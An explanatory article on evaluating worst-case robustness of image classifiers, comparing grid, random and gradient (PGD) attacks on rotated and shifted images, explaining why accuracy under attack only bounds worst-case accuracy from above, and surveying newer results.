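# Grid search, random search and gradient attacks as measures of worst-case robustness

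## What an attack can and cannot show about worst-case accuracy

Worst-case robustness is how reliably a machine-learning model gives the right answer when somebody alters its input in the most damaging way that a fixed set of rules allows. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A network that recognises a photograph of a dog may label it a cat after a pixel change no human would notice, or after a rotation of a few degrees. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

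Researchers usually measure worst-case robustness by attacking the model. They search for an alteration of each test image that makes the model misclassify it, then count the images for which the search succeeds. The search can try every point on a grid, draw points at random, or follow the gradient of the model's error, and these methods can give very different counts for the same network. Interpreting the counts requires a few definitions and one inequality.

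### The classifier, its loss and its margin

An image classifier $f$ takes a list $x$ of pixel values and returns one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. It predicts the class with the highest score. A loss $L(f(x), y)$ compares the scores with the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so the loss grows as that probability shrinks.

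The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If a model scores a picture of a dog 4.1 for dog, 3.6 for cat and 0.2 for fox, the margin is 0.5. If an alteration to the picture raises the cat score to 4.3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the margin falls to −0.2 and the model wrongly answers "cat".

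A correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Given a picture of a dog, a model that assigns 30% to dog and 7% to each of ten other classes is right, with a cross-entropy loss of about 1.2. A model that assigns 45% to dog and 55% to cat is wrong, with a loss of about 0.8. An attacker who maximizes the loss is therefore using a proxy for the real goal, which is misclassification. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) instead minimize the margin between raw scores, because these respond more nearly linearly than probabilities to changes in the image, which makes the search easier.

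### Two standard perturbation sets

The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker may use, and normally $x$ itself. Whoever defines the set should include only inputs that have the same correct label as $x$.

The most studied sets limit pixel changes by an $\ell_p$ norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers:

$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

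When $p = \infty$, the size of a change is the largest change to any pixel value, so no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. When $p = 2$, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the two images, and the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

Papers in this literature very often limit the change to each colour value to 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up to eight steps up or down, about 3% of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses this limit for CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Other papers keep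 the 0–255 scale and write the 8/255 limit as $\varepsilon = 8$.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. If each can take any of 17 whole-number levels, the set around one image contains roughly $10^{3780}$ images, which is too many to check individually.

Rotations with translations make a much smaller family. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe each member by three numbers: an angle $\theta$, a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. With the centre of the image as the origin, the pixel at $(u, v)$ moves to a new position $(u', v')$, where

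$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

New positions rarely land exactly on the pixel grid, so the software interpolates between neighbouring pixels, and it fills the empty corners with black. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. A slight rotation looks harmless to a person but changes many pixel values by a lot, so the rotated image can lie far outside the 8/255 set. Robustness to rotations and shifts is therefore a separate claim from robustness within the 8/255 set.

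### Worst-case accuracy and accuracy under attack

Take $n$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Worst-case accuracy is the share of them that the model gets right on every member of the perturbation set:

$$\text{WCA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, m(x', y_i) > 0 \ \text{for every } x' \in S(x_i) \,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An attack $A$ is a procedure that takes an image and returns one member of its perturbation set, the most damaging it has found. Accuracy under attack is the share of images on which it finds no error:

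$$\text{AUA}(A) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, m(A(x_i), y_i) > 0 \,\big]$$

The first formula describes the model and the perturbation set, while the second also contains $A$. Papers use "robust accuracy" and "adversarial accuracy" for either, so readers have to check which one a table reports. Both formulas assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Croce and colleagues point out that the definition itself has to change for randomised models.

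If the attack returns an $x'$ in $S(x_i)$ with a negative margin, image $i$ counts as an error in worst-case accuracy. Anyone can confirm the error by running the model on $x'$, regardless of how the attack found it.

If the attack finds no point that the model misclassifies, the experimenter knows only that the model is right on the points the search visited. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model is right on every point in $S(x_i)$. An image that meets this condition always survives the attack, but an image can also survive because the search missed a point where the model is wrong. Accuracy under attack is therefore greater than or equal to worst-case accuracy.

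A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is, and testing on more images does not remove this bias. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, so a larger sample makes it more reliable, but with a weak attack a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and they showed that it can be large. An image defence named PixelDefend had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, but less than 10% under theirs.

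The accuracy measured under an attack is sometimes higher than any classifier's worst-case accuracy could be. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 0.7$ on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can tell which class it came from. The 70% was measured with an attack that took a single gradient step and did not find this grey image.

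### Certificates, and an example with ten images

A certificate is a proof that no member of $S(x)$ makes the model fail on $x$. The programs that look for such proofs, called verifiers, err in the opposite direction from attacks. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, states the guarantee: if the model is not robust at an input, a deterministic verifier always answers "not verified" (a probabilistic one does so with a stated probability such as 99.9%). The reverse does not hold. A verifier that reasons with loose approximations can fail to certify an input that is in fact robust, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats this undercounting as a central problem with certified scores. Putting the pieces together gives

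$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Imagine ten test images. An attack fools the model on four of them, and a verifier certifies three others.

| Images | Attack | Verifier | What the experimenter knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | finds an error | no certificate | the model fails somewhere in $S(x)$ |
| 5–7 | finds nothing | certificate | the model is right on all of $S(x)$ |
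| 8–10 | finds nothing | no certificate | neither of these |

Accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 30%, so worst-case accuracy is 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. The experimenter cannot tell whether the model is robust on images 8 to 10. The attack's failure on them does not justify calling them "probably robust" without separate evidence that the attack rarely misses an error when one exists. A better attack might find an error on image 8 and lower accuracy under attack to 50%, and a tighter verifier might certify image 9 and raise certified accuracy to 40%. Another model that scores 50% under a stronger attack may well be more robust than this one.

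Running a second attack helps if the experimenter combines the results image by image. Suppose that, out of ten images, the first attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 and the second on images 3, 4, 8 and 9. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 60%, but together they fool the model on six different images, so the combined accuracy is 40%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for this per-example score instead of the lowest single average, since an attacker can pick a different method for each image.

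Most published figures for worst-case accuracy still come from attacks, although certificates are also available. Certified accuracy is often far below the true value unless the network was trained for certification, and that training lowers standard accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training. Computing worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard for $\ell_p$ sets even for single-layer networks, and in practice no known method scales to large networks. It can be done for some small ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) determined whether each test image could be successfully attacked for several digit classifiers. For one of them, the true worst-case accuracy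 was 51.0%, compared with 60.8% measured by a standard gradient attack.

Even certificates for every image in the test set prove nothing about the model's robustness on new images, as Carlini and colleagues note.

### The worst case against the average case

Worst-case accuracy differs from accuracy on randomly altered images. If the model fails on 1% of the members of $S(x)$ for some image $x$, that image contributes 0.99 to the average over random alterations but 0 to worst-case accuracy.

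A few hundred or a few thousand random draws estimate average accuracy well, but they can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they almost certainly couldn't tell the system from one that never fails. A directed search might find the failure, which is a reason to attack a model even where no real attacker exists.

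RobustBench has separate leaderboards for worst-case and average-case robustness. For common corruptions, which are changes to an image that can occur naturally, it averages accuracy over the types and severities of corruption instead of reporting accuracy on the worst one.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the perturbation set, what the attacker knows and can query, and the resources it can use. Carlini and colleagues insist that every robustness claim state one, because without it the claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

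White-box access means that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks more broadly, as those that assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and says the main reason to study them is to test systems against worst-case adversaries. Query access means that the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, either labels alone or confidence scores. Gray-box settings fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Grid search and random search over rotations need only query access, while a gradient attack normally needs the weights.

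Worst-case accuracy does not depend on what the attacker knows, because hiding the weights does not change whether $S(x)$ contains a harmful member. Evaluators therefore assume the attacker has full access to the model, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against one with only query access, because the white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and send queries. But a particular gradient attack with full access can still do worse than a simple search that only sends queries, so robustness to that gradient attack does not imply robustness to the search.

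### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack on $\ell_p$ sets is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training uses gradients to change the weights so that the loss falls, while PGD holds the weights fixed and uses gradients to change the image so that the loss rises. For the $\ell_\infty$ set, it runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point $x^0$ in $S(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
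3. Project the result back into $S(x)$: wherever a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, reset it to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\operatorname{sgn}$ for the sign of each entry:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, an attack can move a pixel value of 100 anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises as the pixel brightens, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move at once, each according to the sign of its own gradient. For the $\ell_2$ set, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is at most $\varepsilon$.

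PGD climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest in the set. The result also depends on the attack's settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With $\varepsilon = 8$, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one full-size gradient step, to 50.0% with seven smaller steps, and to 45.8% with twenty. An evaluator who stopped after the single-step attack would have overestimated the network's worst-case accuracy by at least ten points. Restarting from other random points can lower the figure further. On their handwritten-digit network, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start and 90.4% after 40 steps from each of 20 starts.

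## Grid, random and gradient adversaries on rotated and shifted images

The choice of attack can change measured accuracy much more for rotations and shifts than for pixel changes, where extra gradient steps and restarts usually lower it by a few points at a time. Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted images to attack a CIFAR-10 network, and measured an accuracy of 62.69% with gradient ascent, 20.13% with ten random tries per image, and 2.80% when they tried every point on a fairly coarse grid.

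Engstrom and colleagues first reported the effect in a 2017 workshop paper on handwritten digits. Their full study, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, adds colour photographs and the random attack.

### Following the gradient of an angle

Write $T(x; \delta u, \delta v, \theta)$ for the image $x$ after a rotation by $\theta$ and a shift by $(\delta u, \delta v)$. The attacker wants the three numbers that make the loss as large as possible:

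$$\max_{\delta u,\, \delta v,\, \theta} L\big(f(T(x; \delta u, \delta v, \theta)),\, y\big)$$

The search stays within 30 degrees and roughly 10% of the image size, which on ImageNet allows shifts of up to 24 pixels.

As an example, take $\theta = 30°$, $\delta u = 3$ and $\delta v = 0$. A pixel at $(10, 4)$, counted from the centre of the image, moves to

$$u' = 10\cos 30° - 4\sin 30° + 3 \approx 9.66, \qquad v' = 10\sin 30° + 4\cos 30° \approx 8.46$$

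The new image has pixels only at whole-number positions, and $(9.66, 8.46)$ is not one. The software therefore works backwards from each pixel of the new image to the matching point in the original, which usually lies between pixels. It then sets the new pixel's colour by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four pixels around that point. If the point lies 0.7 of the way from one column to the next and 0.2 of the way from one row to the next, the four weights are 0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14.

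When the angle changes slightly, these weights change slightly too, so each new pixel value has a derivative with respect to the angle. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i} \cdot \frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the pixel gradient that ordinary PGD uses. The second is the rate at which pixel value $i$ changes as the picture turns. On CIFAR-10 the sum runs over 3,072 values and yields a single number, whose sign gives the direction of rotation that raises the loss. The gradients for the two shifts are computed the same way. The attack can then follow the gradient as before, but it adjusts only the angle and the two shifts instead of 3,072 pixel values.

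### The three attacks

The first-order adversary starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step is 0.01 times the parameter range, or 0.6 degrees for a 60-degree range. Two hundred full steps could cross that range twice, so the attack has enough steps to reach any angle.

The grid adversary tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, all equally spaced. On CIFAR-10 the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are 2 degrees apart. This makes $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ versions of each image, including the unaltered one, and the image counts as an error if the network misclassifies any of them.

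The worst-of-10 adversary draws ten random combinations of angle and shifts and keeps the one on which the network does worst. A worst-of-$k$ adversary with a larger $k$ covers more of the perturbation set and behaves more like a grid search.

Engstrom and colleagues ran all three attacks on MNIST (28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets, a standard design of the time, for the other two. The table gives accuracies for networks with standard training and for "augmented" networks, which were trained on images randomly rotated and shifted within the same range as the attack.

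| | MNIST standard | MNIST augmented | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 augmented | ImageNet standard | ImageNet augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31% | 99.53% | 92.62% | 90.02% | 75.96% | 65.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 99.35% | 60.93% | 90.92% | 63.39% | 68.60% |
| First-order, 200 steps | 79.84% | 98.78% | 62.69% | 85.92% | 63.12% | 66.05% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 98.33% | 20.13% | 79.92% | 47.83% | 50.62% |
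| Grid, 775 points | 26.02% | 95.79% | 2.80% | 58.92% | 31.42% | 32.90% |

The grid is the strongest of the three attacks in every column, and the gradient attack is the weakest. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the gradient attack overstates worst-case accuracy by about 60 points or more and does no better than a single random transformation, which uses one query and leaves accuracy at 60.93%. On the standard ImageNet network, the gradient attack and the single random transformation leave almost the same accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's weakness to the loss, which has many low local peaks where gradient ascent gets stuck.

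On the augmented ImageNet network, accuracy is slightly higher under the gradient attack (66.05%) than with no attack (65.96%). This network does better on randomly transformed images than on unaltered ones, and the attack starts from a random transformation. Grid search can't produce such a result because its grid includes the unaltered image. An evaluator can prevent it for any attack by counting the original image as one of the candidates.

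Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues found an even larger gap in the workshop paper *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, where they attacked two MNIST networks with the same limits on angle and shift. One network had standard training. The other had adversarial training, in which the developers ran PGD on the training images and taught the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Gradient ascent left the two networks with 63.78% and 73.61% accuracy, while a grid of 4,900 points left 0.01% and 0.00%. Here gradient ascent did clearly beat a single random transformation, which left about 81% on both. The standard network in the 2019 study kept 26.02% under a coarser grid, but it was also a different network, so the two figures don't show how much the grid spacing matters.

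### Rotations and shifts together

The grid adversary searches angles and shifts jointly. On MNIST, a grid of shifts alone leaves the standard network with 89.80% accuracy, and a grid of rotations alone leaves 70.98%. These two grids find errors on 10% and 29% of the images, or at most 39% combined, while the joint grid finds errors on 74%. At least 35% of the images therefore fail only when they are rotated and shifted at once.

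On CIFAR-10, rotations lower accuracy more than shifts do. Accuracy is 24.71% under the grid of rotations, 66.17% under the grid of shifts, and 2.80% under both together.

Engstrom and colleagues also marked which rotation angles cause errors on individual ImageNet images. These angles often form separate ranges, with angles that cause no error between them. A tester who tries only the two most extreme rotations can therefore miss errors at smaller angles.

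### Lost image content

Rotating or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame. If the object can't be identified without the missing part, the altered picture doesn't belong in the perturbation set, and the low accuracies might be weak evidence about the network's robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the errors came from lost image content by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and training new networks on the padded pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 91.81% of unaltered padded images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 25.51% under worst-of-10 and 6.55% under the grid, only a few points higher than without the canvas. On ImageNet, the padded network's accuracy fell from 73.60% to 15.38% under the grid, below the original network's 31.42%. Lost content therefore can't be the main cause of the errors.

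Engstrom and colleagues briefly tried filling the empty corners of rotated images with mirrored image content instead of black, and networks trained with one fill lost a significant amount of accuracy when tested with the other. A description of a perturbation set such as "rotations up to 30 degrees" is therefore incomplete unless it names the fill.

### Why ten random draws find so many errors

The worst-of-$k$ adversary is simple enough to analyse exactly. Suppose that a share $p$ of the allowed transformations of an image fools the network. One random draw misses them with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^k$. The attack succeeds with probability

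$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If an image has a large weak region, with $p = 0.2$, ten draws succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. If the region is small, with $p = 0.01$, that probability falls to $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$, and the attacker needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of success.

Using the average $p$ in the formula can greatly underestimate the share of a test set that survives repeated draws. The standard CIFAR-10 network is right on 60.93% of random transformations, so the average $p$ is 0.39. If every image had this $p$, the share surviving ten draws would be $0.6093^{10}$, or about 0.7%. The measured share is 20.13%, nearly thirty times as large.

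The prediction fails because $p$ differs between images. If half of the images had $p = 0.69$ and the other half had $p = 0.09$, the average would still be 0.39. After ten draws, almost none of the first half would survive, but 39% of the second half would, so accuracy under the attack would be about 19.5%. This split is invented, and many others would fit the measured figure equally well. For a given average $p$, any variation between images raises the share that survives above what it would be if all images had the same $p$.

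Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points at which the network misclassifies each image. For most images there are only a few, but a sizeable minority are misclassified at 20% or more of the grid points. On MNIST, this is true of about a tenth of the images that the network normally gets right.

The uniform prediction is even further off on ImageNet, where it gives about 1% after ten draws and the measured figure is 47.83%. The images range from the 24% that the network misclassifies unaltered to the 31% that it classifies correctly at all 775 grid points.

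An evaluator therefore can't calculate worst-case accuracy from average accuracy. The search may still be far from finished after a steep drop in accuracy over the first ten draws, because the network tends to fail first on images with large $p$, and further draws rarely succeed on most of the images that remain. On at least 17% of the test images, the standard CIFAR-10 network withstood ten random draws even though the grid contains a transformation that fools it.

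### A weak attack can reverse a ranking

A weak attack can overstate the robustness of one network more than another's, so it may not show which of the two is more robust. The appendix to the 2019 paper gives an example, comparing standard networks with networks adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ pixel changes.

| Network | One random transformation | First-order | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
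| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, standard | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |

Under the first-order attack, pixel training on CIFAR-10 appears to cut robustness to rotations and shifts almost in half, from 62.69% to 33.24%. Under the grid, both networks fail on nearly every image, and the pixel-trained one is slightly ahead. The first-order attack is misleading in the opposite direction on MNIST, where the pixel-trained network is slightly ahead under that attack but 25 points behind under the grid.

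On CIFAR-10, the two networks are about equally accurate under one random transformation. Following the gradient lowers the pixel-trained network's accuracy by another 25 points but leaves the standard network's unchanged. Most of the gap between the networks in the first-order column therefore comes from how well the attack works on each. The attack overstates worst-case accuracy by at least 60 points on the standard network and at least 27 on the pixel-trained one.

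Worst-of-10 ranks the MNIST networks in the same order as grid search, by a wide margin, but on CIFAR-10 the networks nearly tie, with the standard network slightly ahead. The grid results are also only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. A finer grid could change the order again, particularly on CIFAR-10, where the two networks are about 3 points apart.

### Training against rotations and shifts

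The choice of attack also affects what a network learns. Random augmentation raised accuracy under grid search from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Engstrom and colleagues then used the worst-of-10 adversary in training, drawing ten transformations for each image and training on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower, while a full grid search would have made it hundreds of times slower.

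On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the grid from 59% to 69%. Accuracy on random transformations rose only from 90.92% to 92.35%, so a developer who tracked only average accuracy would have missed most of the improvement. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid rose from 33% to 53%.

They also had the network classify several random transformations of each input and took the most common answer. With both methods together, the best networks reached 98% accuracy under grid search on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Because the transformations are random, the answer for the same picture can vary from run to run, so these figures depend partly on chance.

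### Rotation and shift errors in newer models

These networks date from 2017 to 2019, and image models are now much larger and trained on far more data. Newer studies show that small shifts and rotations still cause errors. None of the studies below repeats the comparison of grid, random and gradient attacks, and several measure something other than worst-case accuracy.

The evidence is clearest for shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the cropping window over ImageNet photographs, so that content leaves the frame at one edge and new content enters at the opposite edge, as when a camera turns slightly. They tested open-CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned web images. With one-pixel shifts, a random shift left the model's label unchanged 94.44% of the time, and 85.37% of images kept their label under the worst shift. With nine-pixel shifts,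 these figures fell to 90.54% and 65.25%, drops of about 4 and 20 points. The figures measure whether the label stayed the same, regardless of whether it was correct.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured worst-case accuracy over a grid. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and tested them on every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, 169 shifts in all. Pixels that left one side re-entered on the other, so no content was lost. XCiT-Small classified 82.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly and 70.9% under the worst shift, although a random shift left 91.4% of its predictions unchanged. The smaller XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. A redesigned XCiT-Small, built to respond consistently to shifts, fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original on the same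 machine.

The available figures for how current image classifiers handle rotation are averages. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 38.8% for a vision transformer and 48.0% for a ResNet-50 on a benchmark of rotated ImageNet objects. The benchmark also pastes the objects onto new backgrounds, so rotation is not the only cause of the errors. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested a different task, labelling the regions of a picture using features from DINOv2, a widely used vision model. The overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.762 to 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation but was still 0.760 after a wrap-around shift.

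Lindner and colleagues also give newer evidence on how to search over rotations. To undo a transformation before the network classifies the picture, they searched for the rotation, scaling or shear that makes the picture look most like the training data. They compared nine search methods, including gradient descent from several random starts. The best method overall drew random candidates, then improved the most promising ones with gradient steps. This suggests that gradients can help in a space with few parameters once random sampling has found a good place to start.

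*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can recognise a rotation. The models saw pairs of pictures and had to say whether rotating the first could produce the second. On photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 92.7%. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, they scored about 76% and 77%, where guessing gives 50%. Recognising a rotation is a different skill from naming a rotated object, so these scores are not accuracies under a rotation attack.

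Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, came closer to the original setting. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions about 560 pictures before and after slightly altering them. Both models now have successors. Horizontal wrap-around shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 7–8% of the answers, but 17–19% of the pictures had at least one changed answer across the eight shifts. If every picture were equally vulnerable, the worst-of-$k$ formula would give 44–49%. The changes are concentrated in a minority of pictures, as the errors were on CIFAR-10.

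Rotating the pictures by 30 degrees in each direction changed 8% of the answers, and at least one of the two rotations affected 15–16% of the pictures. Very few pictures can have been affected by both, since two angles at 8% each could affect at most 16%. A search over the angles in between would probably find more affected pictures. A rotation can legitimately change the answers to questions about direction, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. When Rosenfeld and colleagues separated those questions out in a further test, a considerable number of the other answers still changed after a rotation.

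## Why gradient ascent fails with three parameters and works with thousands

Gradient ascent on angle and shift worked no better than a single random guess on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, although the same method is the standard attack for pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the loss. The loss over angle and shift has many low peaks where the search gets stuck. The loss over pixel changes also has many peaks, but they are about equally high, so it matters little which one the search reaches. A full explanation also has to account for why random guessing finds errors easily among rotations but almost never among small pixel changes.

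### The loss over angle and shift

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy loss for every combination of rotation and horizontal shift on a few random images from each dataset. The resulting surfaces, whose height is the loss, contain many low local peaks. At a local peak, every small change of angle or shift lowers the loss, so gradient ascent stops there, even if the network still classifies the picture correctly and a much higher peak lies ten degrees away. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives almost no indication of which direction raises the loss.

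The scattered fooling angles are consistent with this explanation. The network is right at the angles between two separate fooling ranges, and a search that only climbs can't cross that dip in loss. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) plots the fooling angles of 100 CIFAR-10 images for several networks. The angles were more fragmented for networks trained on a mixture of original and altered images than for networks trained on altered images alone.

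The surfaces are suggestive, but they cover only a handful of images and two of the three parameters. A search stuck on a peak in one of these plots might still escape by changing the third parameter, the vertical shift.

### The loss over pixel changes

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to examine the peaks in the loss as pixels change. They took five pictures from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and tested both a network with standard training and an adversarially trained one. For each picture, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the $\ell_\infty$ set and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. For each picture and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

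The runs found different peaks. Two end points typically lay about as far apart as two random points in the set, and the changes that led to them were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. An attacker can therefore start almost anywhere and reach about the same loss.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods would rarely find. Ten pictures are too few to show how often such peaks occur.

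Attacks from different starts can reach similar losses and still differ in whether they fool the network. Suppose a network divides nearly all its probability for a picture of a dog between dog and cat. It errs when the probability of dog falls below 50%, or equivalently when the loss exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If different starts lead to losses between 0.66 and 0.72, only some of them fool the network. Restarts can therefore still uncover errors on borderline images. Against a 100-step attack, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 91.8% accuracy with one start and 89.3% with 20.

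Adding many restarts lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) more than adding steps did. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach independently measured 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. He used 1,000 test images, so sampling error could account for a point or two of the difference. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained for robustness.

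Restarts also help against newer architectures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two versions of attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. Running PGD from three random starts raised the attack's success rate on vision transformers and CLIP models, but did not change which version of attention looked more vulnerable.

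Some networks depart much further from the pattern that Mądry and colleagues found. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined defences that add a penalty on the network's raw scores during training. Two of these defences distorted the loss so that PGD with default settings often failed even though the networks were not robust, a problem called gradient masking. Many restarts combined with a search over PGD's settings found the errors. Gradient ascent can therefore fail even with thousands of parameters to adjust.

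### Number of parameters or size of change

Engstrom and colleagues conjectured in their 2017 workshop paper that the peaks obstruct the search so badly because there are so few parameters. They did not derive this, but a simplified calculation shows one way the number of parameters matters.

Suppose the loss is linear and the attacker can move each of $d$ parameters up or down by a fixed amount, which raises or lowers the loss by one unit. The gradient gives the right direction for every parameter, so following it raises the loss by $d$ units. Random directions change the loss by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}$ units.

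| | Following the gradient | Typical size of a random change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 parameters | 3 units | 1.7 units |
| 3,072 parameters | 3,072 units | 55 units |

Three parameters allow only eight combinations of directions, so ten random tries have a 74% chance of including the best one. Random tries will practically never find it with 3,072 parameters. The gradient therefore helps far more in the larger problem, even with a linear loss, which has no peaks to get stuck on.

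The size of the change may also matter. A change of up to 8/255 barely alters a picture, and Mądry and colleagues observe that for small $\varepsilon$ the loss is often close enough to linear for a single gradient step to do nearly as well as many. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees changes many of its pixel values by large amounts, and the loss can rise and fall more along the way. None of these experiments varies the number of parameters and the size of the change separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

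### When an ascent beats a random draw

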